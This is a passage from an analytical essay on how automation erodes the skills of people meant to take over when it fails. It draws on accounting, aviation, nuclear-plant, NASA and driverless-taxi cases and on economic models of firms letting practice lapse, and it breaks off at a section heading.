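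Even a deliberate test has to be fairly large to detect a loss of skill. Gan and Gan calculate what an employer could learn by giving reviewers 100 pieces of work that contain an error and 100 that don't. The test could tell reviewers who catch half of the errors from reviewers who catch 90%. But if the first group lost 15% of its trained skill between two such tests, the loss would be too small to distinguish from chance.

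### The accountants who lost their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm where managers withdrew the staff's software, and the staff then discovered what they could no longer do. The firm, in northern Europe, had nearly 1,000 employees and did accounting for other companies. This included accounting for *fixed assets*, such as buildings, machines and cars, which lose value over the years. The loss of value recorded in a company's accounts can differ from the loss it reports for tax, and if accountants don't keep track of the difference, it can build up for years and become hard to trace.

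Doing this by hand took a lot of time. In 2008 the firm bought a program that calculated the figures and produced reports formatted like the tax form. It worked extremely well. In 2015 upper management dropped it to run everything on one central system. That system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets.

Some months later, clients and the tax agency started asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had allocated the differences between the two sets of figures. The old program had done this automatically, and one accountant said they hadn't known it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the software company to correct the reports.

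These accountants were no longer aware of a whole step in their work, so they could not have warned anyone that they were unable to do it. A pilot who is out of practice at crosswind landings, by contrast, still knows that crosswinds exist.

The case fits all four premises fairly well. For seven years, nobody saw the accountants work without the program. They made so few errors with it that the tax agency, which had often queried their reports, almost stopped contacting them. Some of them had years of manual experience. The firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but it only encouraged the others to attend outside training and never assessed their skills in this work. The accountant responsible for the rules left soon after the firm stopped using the program.

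The head of the department knew the work well and was surprised to find that her staff didn't. When she asked one of them where some numbers in a tax report came from, the employee said they came from the program's report. A manager could have discovered the problem by asking one such question while the firm still relied on the program.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues came across the lost skills while studying automation in general. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 people at the firm, and three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling without the program. The researchers returned for more interviews in 2017 and 2020, and spoke to the software company and a national association of accounting firms. In all, they conducted 25 interviews with 16 people.

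They explained what had happened with four feedback loops:

- Careful work builds skill, which makes the task less of a burden.
- Relying on the program also makes the task less of a burden, and does so immediately.
- Accountants who rely on the program become complacent and work less carefully. They lose skill, which would make the task harder to do by hand, so they rely on the program more.
- Reliance improves the firm's results, so its managers become complacent too. They stop enforcing training, the accountants work less carefully, and their skill declines further.

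Careful work and reliance each relieve the burden that prompted them, but the two loops that involve complacency reinforce themselves. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use "complacency" to mean a feeling that all is well, which is broader than checking too rarely. The loop involving the managers adds to Bainbridge's account because it suggests that good results can weaken the training that would have protected the accountants' skills.

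The loops are a plausible reading of the interviews, but the researchers drew them to fit the interviews, so the fit does not test them. The researchers later checked with practising accountants that the model was understandable and relevant to their work, but this does not show that it is true. They relied on what people remembered rather than measuring skill or complacency, and only four employees had experienced the loss first-hand. Two of those four had joined the department around the time the program arrived and had never learned the finer points, so it seems that some employees' skills faded while others never acquired them. Some of the difficulty may also have come from replacing a purpose-built program with spreadsheets, which would slow down even skilled staff.

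We also can't tell from one firm how often this happens, especially as the researchers noticed the loss only because it had already caused trouble. The earlier *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) appears to describe the same firm rather than a second case.

The accountants did recover, and by the middle of 2017 their skills were clearly improving. They studied the old program's manual and the tax rules, worked through example cases together, and attended outside training, which managers now made compulsory. The firm could wait two years for this because a firm can usually survive correcting a tax report late.

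### Hand flying in US airlines

In aviation, the regulator did notice the problem. In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent US airlines a one-page safety alert. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported that a recent analysis of data from normal flights, incidents and accidents had identified an increase in manual handling errors. The alert warned that continuous use of automatic systems does not reinforce manual skills, and encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand.

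The best objection to the claim that unaided performance goes unobserved comes from aviation, where pilots hand-fly part of many flights and aircraft record what they do. With records from enough flights, an analyst can find a small change in pilots' error rate, even if no single airline would notice it.

In September 2013 a joint government and industry working group reported much the same problem. It found weaknesses in pilots' knowledge and skills that had led to more handling errors, and recommended standards and guidance to maintain manual flying, including opportunities to practise. The alert had largely been a response to concerns from this group and an earlier committee, so the group's report doesn't count as independent confirmation.

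The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) concluded that the FAA was not well positioned to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. The FAA had not found out whether hand flying had increased since its alert.

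An increase in errors is hard to interpret without knowing how many hours pilots fly by hand. Suppose pilots make 100 handling errors in one year, when they fly 10,000 hours by hand, and 110 errors in a year soon after. Their error rate in the later year is more than double if they fly only 5,000 hours by hand, but slightly lower if they fly 12,000.

The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, which shows that such analysis is feasible. Two of the nine discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, where its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew.

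Airline pilots also take regular tests, but these could miss a loss of skill because the FAA let pilots use varying levels of automation in many of them. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most of the pilots he tested "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the risk of making a mistake while being graded. An airline could therefore test every pilot on schedule and still learn mostly about how well they fly with the autopilot.

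The FAA also could not have relied on pilots' own assessments of their skills. The auditors cite a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots then flew a series of manoeuvres using only basic instruments. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, their average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns. The study shows that the pilots were below standard and overrated themselves, but it doesn't show how much their skills had declined because it had no earlier scores for them.

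By the time of the audit, the FAA had written a rule that would require simulator training in several manual skills, including hand-flying arrivals and departures and flying without reliable airspeed readings. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. When the auditors asked for standards to determine whether pilots were getting enough training to maintain their manual skills, the FAA pointed to this rule. The auditors replied that the FAA hadn't explained how it knew the new training would be enough.

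In May 2017, the FAA issued another alert urging airlines to let pilots fly by hand (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*). EASA, Europe's regulator, has updated its own bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), and still marks the recommendations as not mandatory.

So the FAA found the problem in the results of many flights but had no routine way to track it. It still did better than the accounting firm. A refinery where operators take over once a year would have had neither the warning nor the data to look for the problem.

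### Letting skill go on purpose

People can also know that the fallback is weakening and let it happen. Gan and Gan show this with a mathematical model of an organisation that knows exactly how skilled its people are and how fast they will lose that skill. It uses both people and an automated checker, which sometimes fails, to check work for errors. In each period, it decides how much to spend on keeping people skilled, through practice on routine work or separate training, to minimise the total cost of maintaining skill and missing errors.

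The model borrows its account of detection from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to detect something from their readiness to say that they have. The measure of ability is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance in standard deviations between the evidence that faulty work typically produces and the evidence that sound work produces. If people may wrongly reject 5% of sound work, they detect a share of errors equal to

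Φ(*d′* − 1.645)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. In the example Gan and Gan calculate, *d′* comes from three sources:

*d′*² = 0.25 + *K* + *G*

Here 0.25 stands for what anyone could see without special training, *K* for trained skill and *G* for the checker. *G* is 2.25, 6.25 or 16 for a weak, medium or strong checker, and 0 when the checker has failed.

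Gan and Gan calculated how much skill the organisation would keep during a long spell in which the checker worked, and then made the checker fail:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Trained skill (*K*) | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | 1 period later | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
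| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results are simulated. With the strong checker, the organisation detects more errors every day, but when the checker fails, its people catch barely a fifth of the errors. People with no special training would catch 12.6%.

While the checker works, the formula predicts that raising trained skill from 0.48 to 5.12 increases detection from 53% to 87% with the weak checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% with the strong one. Practice costs the same in both cases, so the organisation with the strong checker pays for much less skill.

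A manager who looked only at the daily detection rate would find this very hard to notice. If she replaced the weak checker with the strong one, detection would jump from 86.8% to 99.9%, then slip to 99.3% over the years as people lost their skill. Even after the slip, the rate would be well above where it was before the change.

### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends mostly on the assumption that people and the checker are substitutes, so each adds less when the other is better. Gan and Gan prove that this assumption holds in their model if the organisation tolerates false alarms on more than about 2.3% of sound work. It also holds at stricter limits if the checker catches at least half of the errors without trained people. But it need not hold for every tool. A more detailed scan may be more useful to an expert than to a beginner, so a hospital that buys a better scanner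 might have more reason to train its doctors.

The model also assumes that people contribute while the checker is working. If they mattered only after it failed, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. The assumption is reasonable for reviewers who read the same work as the checker, but less so for an operator who only watches a controller in case it fails.

The exact figures also depend on other choices Gan and Gan made for illustration. In their example, people lose 15% of their trained skill each period unless they renew it. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time in the long run, but its outages are long, so a period in which it works has only a 3% chance of being followed by an outage. The first units of separate training take fewer resources than practice on routine work, so practice disappears before training does. With different numbers, the fall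 from 75.0% to 21.5% could be much smaller.

The recovery in the later columns also depends on the organisation noticing at once that the checker has failed and starting retraining immediately. After ten periods, the gap between the strong and weak checkers has shrunk to about six points. An organisation that didn't notice the failure would have no reason to start retraining, and might also lack the time. How much skill it would need in reserve to cover the wait is a separate calculation.

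The organisation may still have been right to choose the strong checker. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8% of all errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one, even though the strong checker leads to more missed errors during failures (41.3% against 23.0%). The trade-off is the same with the refinery controller, which fails less often but leaves its operators less prepared.

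The choice is easier to criticise if other people bear the harm from errors. When Gan and Gan had the organisation with the medium checker bear only 30% of the harm, it kept less than a quarter as much trained skill and detected 23% of errors, rather than 50%, when the checker first failed. If an airline's passengers or a hospital's patients knew about such a choice, they might reasonably object.

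The planners in the model foresee everything, so a weakened fallback does not by itself show that anyone was fooled. The evidence would have to come from what the managers knew and how they prepared. A company that deliberately let its fallback weaken would presumably have a plan for when the automation failed, such as stopping work until people had retrained. The accounting firm kept sending out reports, and its managers learned what was missing from them when the tax agency asked.

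## Other reasons a transfer of control goes unnoticed

Suppose the accounting firm's managers had tested their staff every year, seen the scores fall, and decided that retraining cost too much. The balance sheets would have gone wrong in the same way, but the managers' decision would have been as much to blame as the lost skill. In other organisations, people lose control of a process without losing any skill.

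In Bainbridge's mechanism, automation takes over the work that kept people able to step in for it, so the human fallback weakens while everyday results improve. Several other mechanisms can also leave people discovering too late that they have lost control. Their predictions differ, so some cases can be used to distinguish between them.

### Drift

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as taking place inside three boundaries. A company that crosses the first goes bankrupt, one that crosses the second gives its staff more work than they can bear, and one that crosses the third has accidents. Managers look for cheaper ways to work and staff look for easier ones, so together they move the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

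Companies usually protect a dangerous process with several defences, and Rasmussen thought this helps hide the movement. When someone weakens one defence, the others still prevent an accident, so nothing visible happens. How much risk one person can safely take also depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defences.

In the refinery, the production manager might run more product through the column because the operator has time to spare. The maintenance manager might put off replacing a level alarm because the operator watches the gauge. The personnel manager might give the operator a second column to watch because the first has an alarm. Each decision would be reasonable if the other managers had changed nothing.

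One of Rasmussen's cases was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. No machine had taken over the crew's work, and he traced the accident to decisions about the ship's design, its loading, its timetable, the docking procedure and the crew's working patterns. People in different departments had made these decisions at different times, and none of them could easily see how the decisions combined.

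If drift is the cause, several unrelated defences, such as alarms and valves, should weaken together, even where nothing is automated. Under Bainbridge's mechanism, people should lose only the abilities they no longer use because a machine does the work. The two can occur together. A pilot who uses the autopilot because it is easier is following what Rasmussen called the gradient toward least effort, and also gets less practice at flying manually.

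An investigator can find cost-cutting before almost any accident, which weakens the drift explanation. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation that reproduces the drift, but the modellers built it from Rasmussen's account, so it shows only that the account is coherent. The theory also has to explain why air travel became safer under heavy commercial pressure. Rasmussen allowed that safety campaigns can counteract the drift, though only while someone keeps them up.

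### Normalisation of deviance

People can also learn to accept a warning they have seen many times. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals (O-rings) in the shuttle's booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept returning, the fixes seemed to work.

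Vaughan, in *System Effects*, compared this with the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after foam broke off and struck it during launch. NASA had known about both problems for years. She gives three reasons why the warnings didn't alarm people:

- Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less damage or none.
- Some were weak, because they came from circumstances so unusual that engineers didn't expect them again.
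- Others became routine, and engineers took the repetition as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

NASA held a formal review before each launch, but top administrators depended on the project groups for their engineering information. They had the formal authority to stop a launch but lacked the information to use that authority well. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy* because the arrangement hid how serious the problems were, even though nobody was hiding the problems.

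If normalisation explains a failure, the organisation's files should contain the warnings and its reasons for accepting them, as NASA's did. The accounting firm had no record of accountants failing to allocate the differences by hand, because none had tried.

One part of Vaughan's account does resemble Bainbridge's. To save money, NASA cut its safety staff and relied more on contractors. Many of its technical experts moved to desk jobs overseeing the contractors' work, which weakened the agency's own expertise. They lost practice by handing their work to other people, much as Bainbridge's operators lost it by handing theirs to a machine. The loss Bainbridge described may therefore result from any kind of delegation, including automation.

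### Saving on practice

A more familiar explanation is that managers understand the risk and accept it to save money, since practice costs money every month and helps only if the automation fails. Vaughan's *Rational choice situated action and the social control of organizations* argues against this explanation of the *Challenger* launch. She thinks NASA's structure, culture and history shaped what its managers wanted and which choices they saw. The explanation could still be right for other organisations.

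Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that knows all this in advance. Its AI does a task better than its worker but sometimes fails, and then the worker has to do the task alone. The firm chooses *h*, the share of the work it routes through her. A higher *h* lowers output while the AI works, but it also affects how skilled she will be later.

Let π be the probability that the AI fails, and let *gap* be the difference between the AI's ability and hers. In each period,

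skill gained = φ × *h* × π × (1 − π) × *gap*

skill lost = γ × (1 − *h*) × (1 − π) × *gap*

Here φ and γ set the speed of learning and forgetting. Singh and colleagues assume that she learns most from an AI that usually works but sometimes fails, which is why the first line contains π × (1 − π). Her skill stays the same when the two amounts are equal, which happens when

*h* = γ / (φπ + γ)

As π falls, this share rises. When the AI is more reliable, she has fewer failures to learn from, so the firm has to route more work through her just to maintain her skill.

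The size of this effect depends on whether she learns only from failures. *The Institutional Window* (2026) changes the assumption so that checking a correct output also teaches her something. The required share still rises with reliability, unless checking a correct output teaches exactly as much as handling a failure. But it can rise much less. With the φ of 0.5 and γ of 0.3 that Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, it comes out like this:

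| How often the AI fails | Share of work needed if only failures teach | Share needed if checking a correct output teaches half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 57% | 45% |
| 10% | 86% | 52% |
| 1% | 98% | 54% |

*The Institutional Window* calculates that radiologists in a hospital department would need to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from the machine to keep their skill. That figure assumes they learn only from failures. If they also learn a good deal from confirming correct readings, they could keep their skill while reading far fewer scans this way.

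Next, the firm decides whether the worker's skill is worth keeping. In the model, her skill matters to future output only when the AI fails, and a more skilled worker earns a higher wage. Singh and colleagues prove that, if workers can't move to another employer, a firm that expects the AI to become more reliable never increases her involvement and often reduces it.

In their illustration, the AI scores 0.5 on an ability scale from 0 to 1. For a worker who scores 0.25, their formulas imply that a firm expecting the AI to fail 35% of the time in the next period should route 61% of the work through her, which keeps her skill at about 0.25. If the firm expects a 33% failure rate, it should route none through her, and her skill falls to 0.21. Other numbers could make the drop in her share of the work less sharp, but they wouldn't reverse its direction.

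Everyone in this firm understands the situation correctly, and the firm lets the human fallback shrink because it expects to need it less, as Gan and Gan's organisation did with its automated checker.

When firms compete for workers, a more reliable AI can lead to either more practice or less. Workers take their skill with them when they leave, so a firm can save on practice and hire people whom another firm has trained. In one example, two identical firms end up with opposite policies, and the firm that provides no practice earns about 4% more per worker than the other. But workers may prefer jobs that build their skill, which gives firms a reason to offer more practice.

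The model is not based on data and covers only two periods. It also assumes that everyone can see how skilled a worker is, which is not true in the accounting firm.

How managers respond when they learn that their staff have lost skills can help show whether they had been unaware of the loss or had accepted it to save money. The accounting firm made training compulsory, which suggests that its managers had been unaware. But the firm no longer had the software by then, so it needed the skills more, and managers who had knowingly let them go would have done the same. The department head's surprise is better evidence that the loss had gone unnoticed. A cleaner test would be to show managers their staff's unaided scores while the automation still worked and see how they respond.

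### Changing the staff or the procedure

An operator can lose effective authority when someone gives her less time to act or more to do. The NRC dealt with such a case in 1997. After a leak, a reactor's emergency pumps first inject water from a tank and must later switch to recirculating the water that has collected in the building. One plant redesigned this switchover in a way that required operators to respond faster and, in certain cases, would stop the flow of water to the core. The new design assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small leak.

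The operators were as skilled as before. The NRC ruled in April 1997 that the new design raised a safety question the agency had not yet reviewed. The regulator could find the problem from documents alone because the plant's licence was based on a written description of how the system worked. Few offices have a document that states how long their staff need to overrule a computer.

Waymo's driverless taxis had a problem of this sort during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cut affected nearly a third of the city and put out many of its traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that cars stopped mid-ride across the city. Videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

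According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some of the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation procedure early in its deployment as a precaution, and it had worked in smaller power cuts.

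A human fallback can become too slow without any loss of skill. Suppose 20 people each answer two requests a minute, or 40 altogether. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute. In a power cut, 60 arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one will wait 15 minutes, though everyone is answering as quickly and as well as before.

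Waymo's account therefore points to limited capacity and an outdated procedure. It doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because the company gave no staff numbers or response times. Staff slowed by lack of practice would also have added to the backlog. Waymo could settle the question by comparing how long staff spent on each request before and during the power cut.

Faster replies might not have cleared the streets. Some of the cars were blocking one another, according to an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Someone would have had to move them in the right order, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

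People knew that computers were driving these cars, but they seem to have overlooked that the fleet had outgrown the procedure for asking a human. Waymo has since begun giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests. Although this change gives the cars more of the decision, Waymo announced it publicly.

### Control that people gave up openly

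Lifts once had operators who worked the controls and levelled the car with each floor. When owners installed automatic lifts, passengers could see that the operator had gone. Passengers can also see that there is no driver on a driverless metro, such as the one that opened in Lille in 1983 or Line 1 in Paris, which ran with drivers for over a century before its conversion. The drivers' skills may well fade after such a conversion, as Bainbridge would predict, but passengers don't mistakenly rely on those drivers, because they are no longer on the trains.

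Designers of driverless lifts and trains also had to plan for the driver's absence. A lift or a train can usually stop and wait for help. The control-room staff who restart trains and the technicians who free trapped passengers are still a human fallback, and they could get out of practice. But the transfer of ordinary driving was no secret, even though it was more complete than in any cockpit.

This suggests that a transfer of control usually goes unnoticed only if someone keeps formal authority. Because the refinery still has an operator in its control room, it looks as if a person could take over. If the company had removed her job, its managers would have had to ask what would happen when a controller got stuck.

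Reactor protection differs because people never controlled the response to the fastest faults. A protection system *trips* the reactor by dropping control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. The NRC's review guidance describes the system as designed to act automatically. Operators couldn't have learned to stop these faults themselves, so they had no such skill to lose.

Regulators also discussed the division of work openly. NRC's *Issue 27* records that reviews of plant designs and emergency procedures had raised the question of which safety actions had to be automatic and which could be left to operators. By 1978 the agency had made this question part of a work programme.

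Operators can still trip a reactor by hand when a fault develops more slowly, and at the Salem plant in New Jersey they had to do so twice in four days.

### When the human hides the machine's failure

On 22 February 1983, the water level in the steam generators of Salem's Unit 1 was falling fast during start-up, and operators tripped the reactor by hand. NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983) records that about three seconds earlier, both circuit breakers that should have tripped it automatically had failed to open. The plant's investigators concentrated on the manual trip and another problem and missed the breaker failure, and staff then restarted the reactor.

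On 25 February, with the reactor at 12% power, the breakers failed again. The operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough*, and this time staff realised that the automatic system hadn't worked. There was no damage, but *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* notes that no US commercial reactor had before failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal. Company officials blamed an inadequate investigation by the plant's managers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A-panel reports on failure at plant in New Jersey* (1983).

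Rasmussen argued that whenever two defences cover the same failure, the success of one can conceal the state of the other. Bainbridge worried that a reliable machine hides a weak human fallback, but people can also hide a machine's faults, as the operators at Salem did when their quick response hid the broken breakers. The case Bainbridge described differs in that the machine's success also weakens the person, while the operators' quick response did not damage the breakers.

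### What accident reports leave out

Most of the cases described so far became known because something went wrong. Suppose that at 100 plants, operators become too slow to overrule the controllers. Eighty plants discover this in a drill or an inspection and correct it. Five of the other 20 have an accident before anyone notices. Someone who reads only the five accident reports will find that nobody noticed the problem in time at any of those plants, and won't learn that 80 others did.

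NASA's history is an example of this selection. Vaughan writes that NASA always stopped flights to fix problems that were a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. Few people have heard of those problems because they caused no disaster, whereas the O-rings and the foam became famous because NASA misjudged them.

The selection also misses hidden transfers that haven't caused an accident. In the example, operators at 15 plants are still too slow, but no accident has revealed it. The accident record therefore can't show whether hidden transfers are common or rare.

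To find out, researchers have to choose organisations whether or not they have had an accident. The auditors who visited nine US airlines chose them at random, but this was a small sample from one industry, and they measured whether the airlines were looking for skill loss, not how much skill the pilots had lost.

### Known for decades

Calling this loss of skill unnoticed may seem odd, because people have warned about it for decades. Wiener and Curry described rusty copilots in 1980, Bainbridge explained the mechanism in 1983, and the FAA warned every US airline in 2013. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years.

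This objection refutes the claim that nobody knew automation could erode skill. But a manager who has read Bainbridge can know about the problem in general without having measured whether her own operators now need four minutes or six to deal with a stuck controller. US airlines and their regulator seem to have been in this position.

People may also know about a danger and tolerate it. NASA had records of the damaged O-rings, so more measurements of the same kind might not have helped unless they had changed how engineers judged the risk. The accounting firm is the clearest example of people not knowing about a danger.

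Managers may choose not to measure their operators' skills. A manager who tests her operators may have to pay for retraining if they fail, and will find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident. If she wants to save money on practice, she therefore also has a reason not to test. Singh and colleagues' model can't capture this, because the firm in it learns how skilled its workers are at no cost.

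### Where Bainbridge's mechanism is needed

In the table, the mechanism is *necessary* if people would probably have kept control, or known they had lost it, if automation had not weakened their abilities. It is *contributory* if it probably made things worse but other causes might have been enough on their own.

| Case | Drift or normalisation | Saving on practice | Staffing or procedure | Bainbridge's mechanism |
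|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Managers gradually stopped enforcing training | Possible, but managers were surprised | Dropping the program exposed the loss | Necessary |
| Hand flying at US airlines | Possible | Possible | Two of nine airlines discouraged it | Probably contributory |
| Air France 447 | Earlier crews had coped with the same fault | Not shown | No training in hand flying at high altitude | Contributory |
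| *Challenger* | Main explanation | Cost and schedule pressure | More work went to contractors | Absent, though delegation had a similar effect |
| Emergency cooling switchover | Not shown | Not shown | Main explanation, and the regulator noticed | Absent |
| Salem breakers | Not shown | Not shown | Poor investigation after the first trip | Absent, since the operators coped |
| Driverless metros and automatic lifts | Not needed | Not needed | Owners removed the operator openly | Not needed, since any loss of skill was not what moved control |
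| Waymo's stoppage | The procedure had outlasted the small fleet | Not shown | Main explanation | Not shown |

In all of these cases, the mechanism can explain why people lose an ability, but the loss goes unnoticed only if they also keep relying on that ability without testing it. If the accounting firm's managers had asked for one set of tax figures a year prepared without the program, the accountants might still have lost the skill, but the managers would have known before they dropped the program.

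## Ways to keep or replace the human fallback

Preparing one set of tax figures a year would hardly have kept the accountants in practice. If an organisation wants people to be able to take over from a machine, it has to give them enough of the right practice and make the machine's failures easy to notice. If that costs too much, it needs a plan that doesn't depend on people taking over.

### Required practice

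US reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts and take a yearly operating test, which is one of the stricter requirements for keeping operators in practice. According to *Subpart F—Licenses* in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), an operator who works too few shifts can't return to the controls until she has spent 40 hours on shift under a licensed operator's direction, toured the whole plant and taken part in shift handovers.

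The minimum of seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter is 56 or 60 hours, most of them probably uneventful. Those hours keep operators familiar with the plant but give them little practice in diagnosing faults or recalling procedures, which are among the skills that fade fastest. The training requirements cover these skills better. Operators must practise 27 listed operations and faults, such as a loss of coolant, with 12 practised every year and the rest every two years. One of the two-yearly faults is the malfunction of an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction, which is close to the takeover that worried Bainbridge.

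The rules have gaps. A senior operator gets credit for directing these exercises, so she can complete them without touching a control. The NRC can also approve a plant's own training programme in place of the list. But NRC inspectors check whether operators meet their licence conditions and how well the plant tests them, so someone outside the company would probably notice if operators stopped practising.

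These rules may soon change. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) listed them for revision in February. In September the agency proposed a wider overhaul of its reactor regulations. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the overhaul would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff, but doesn't mention the shift minimum.

Airline pilots have a lighter rule, the three take-offs and landings every 90 days. Under eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, a pilot has to make them in the type of aircraft she flies or in an approved simulator. If she falls short, she has to make three more under a check pilot's supervision. These must include a take-off with a simulated engine failure and a landing by instruments, down to the lowest limits the airline is allowed to use. For relief pilots on international flights, restoring their landing currency in a simulator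 "has always been a routine chore", according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*

Three landings mostly exercise hand-eye skill, which Casner and colleagues' pilots had largely kept. They do little for navigation without the computer or for diagnosing a faulty instrument, where those pilots did worse. The rule also asks more of a pilot who has lapsed than of one who hasn't, since a pilot who stays current can satisfy it with three uneventful flights. (Airlines' regular training covers engine failures separately.)

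For process plants, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable, and said they would have to pay for simulator practice instead. Suppose a refinery runs two twelve-hour shifts a day, the operator on each shift runs a column by hand for half an hour, and manual control wastes $200 of product an hour. The practice costs $73,000 a year. It also creates some risk, because an operator practising on a real column can disrupt the process.

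In return, the operator keeps her sense of how the column responds and starts the rest of her shift knowing its current state. Her supervisor can also see whether she is struggling. But a sensible company will schedule the half-hour when the column is running steadily, so she won't learn to handle the failures that would force her to take over.

The same idea could work for people who check automated work. Gan and Gan suggest copying three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. Mitchell and colleagues want people who oversee AI agents to regularly do the underlying task without AI. Neither paper tests its proposal, so nobody knows how much practice would be enough.

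### Simulators

A simulator lets operators practise handling failures that would be too dangerous to cause on purpose. The kind of simulator they need depends on the skill. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that pictures of a control panel could teach people to recognise faults that show up in steady readings. If operators have to recognise a fault from how the readings change, they need a simulator that shows those changes over time. To learn fast, accurate reactions, they need one that closely reproduces the plant.

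In 1999 the NRC's staff concluded that a faithful simulator of the operator's own plant could be an acceptable alternative to the real reactor for practising changes to the nuclear reaction (NRC 1999). They based this on more than a decade of successful simulator use in testing and inspection, not on a comparison of operators trained in the two ways. Medicine has some comparisons of training methods. Gan and Gan cite a review in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did.

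Bainbridge pointed out that even a better simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. If a fault has been predicted but has never happened, engineers may not know how the plant would behave. She concluded that training for extreme situations should teach operators general strategies rather than specific responses. Trainers can still surprise operators with rare events they don't know about, and have them practise solving problems with the information they have.

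Annemarie Landman and her colleagues tested part of this idea in 2018. Twenty pilots practised handling control problems in a simulated aircraft largely unfamiliar to them. Ten met the problems in a predictable order and form, while the other ten met them with less warning and more variety. All 20 then faced a surprise that they could handle by applying what they had learned, and the pilots with the varied training did better.

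This result supports varied training over the kind the Air France copilots had received, in which the airspeed readings always failed just after take-off. But the groups were small, and the test came soon after the training, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. The pilots had also practised the principles they needed to handle the surprise. A fault that breaks those principles would be harder to handle, and there is no obvious way to train for it.

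### Returning control at intervals

People might monitor a machine better if they sometimes had to do its work. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation like the one in the complacency experiments. Participants again had to catch malfunctions that an automatic routine missed, this time in the engines.

In the middle of the second session, the experimenters gave the engine task back to one group for ten minutes. A second group got it back only if they had been monitoring badly, and other groups left it to the automation throughout. In the first 40 minutes, all groups caught few of the malfunctions that the automation missed. In the 40 minutes after the manual period, the first two groups caught significantly more.

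That is a good result for ten minutes of manual work out of ninety. The manual period may have reminded people what malfunctions looked like, or broken their habit of ignoring the gauges. It can't have restored lost skill, because nobody had been away from the task for long. A refinery would have to repeat such periods often, and it would need other remedies for skills that fade over years.

Engineers have also designed systems that shift work between the person and the computer according to how busy the person is. Bainbridge described a study by Chu and Rouse in which the computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting if the person was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting if an autopilot was in control. This helps when someone is overloaded, but if the computer always steps in at busy moments, the person practices only at quiet ones and then has to cope alone if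 the computer fails at a busy one.

Each transfer of control also creates difficulties. Bainbridge cited evidence that people take time to shift from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment. They also have to know which tasks the computer is doing. If the computer stops controlling a valve and the operator doesn't notice, the valve is left uncontrolled.

### Making failures visible

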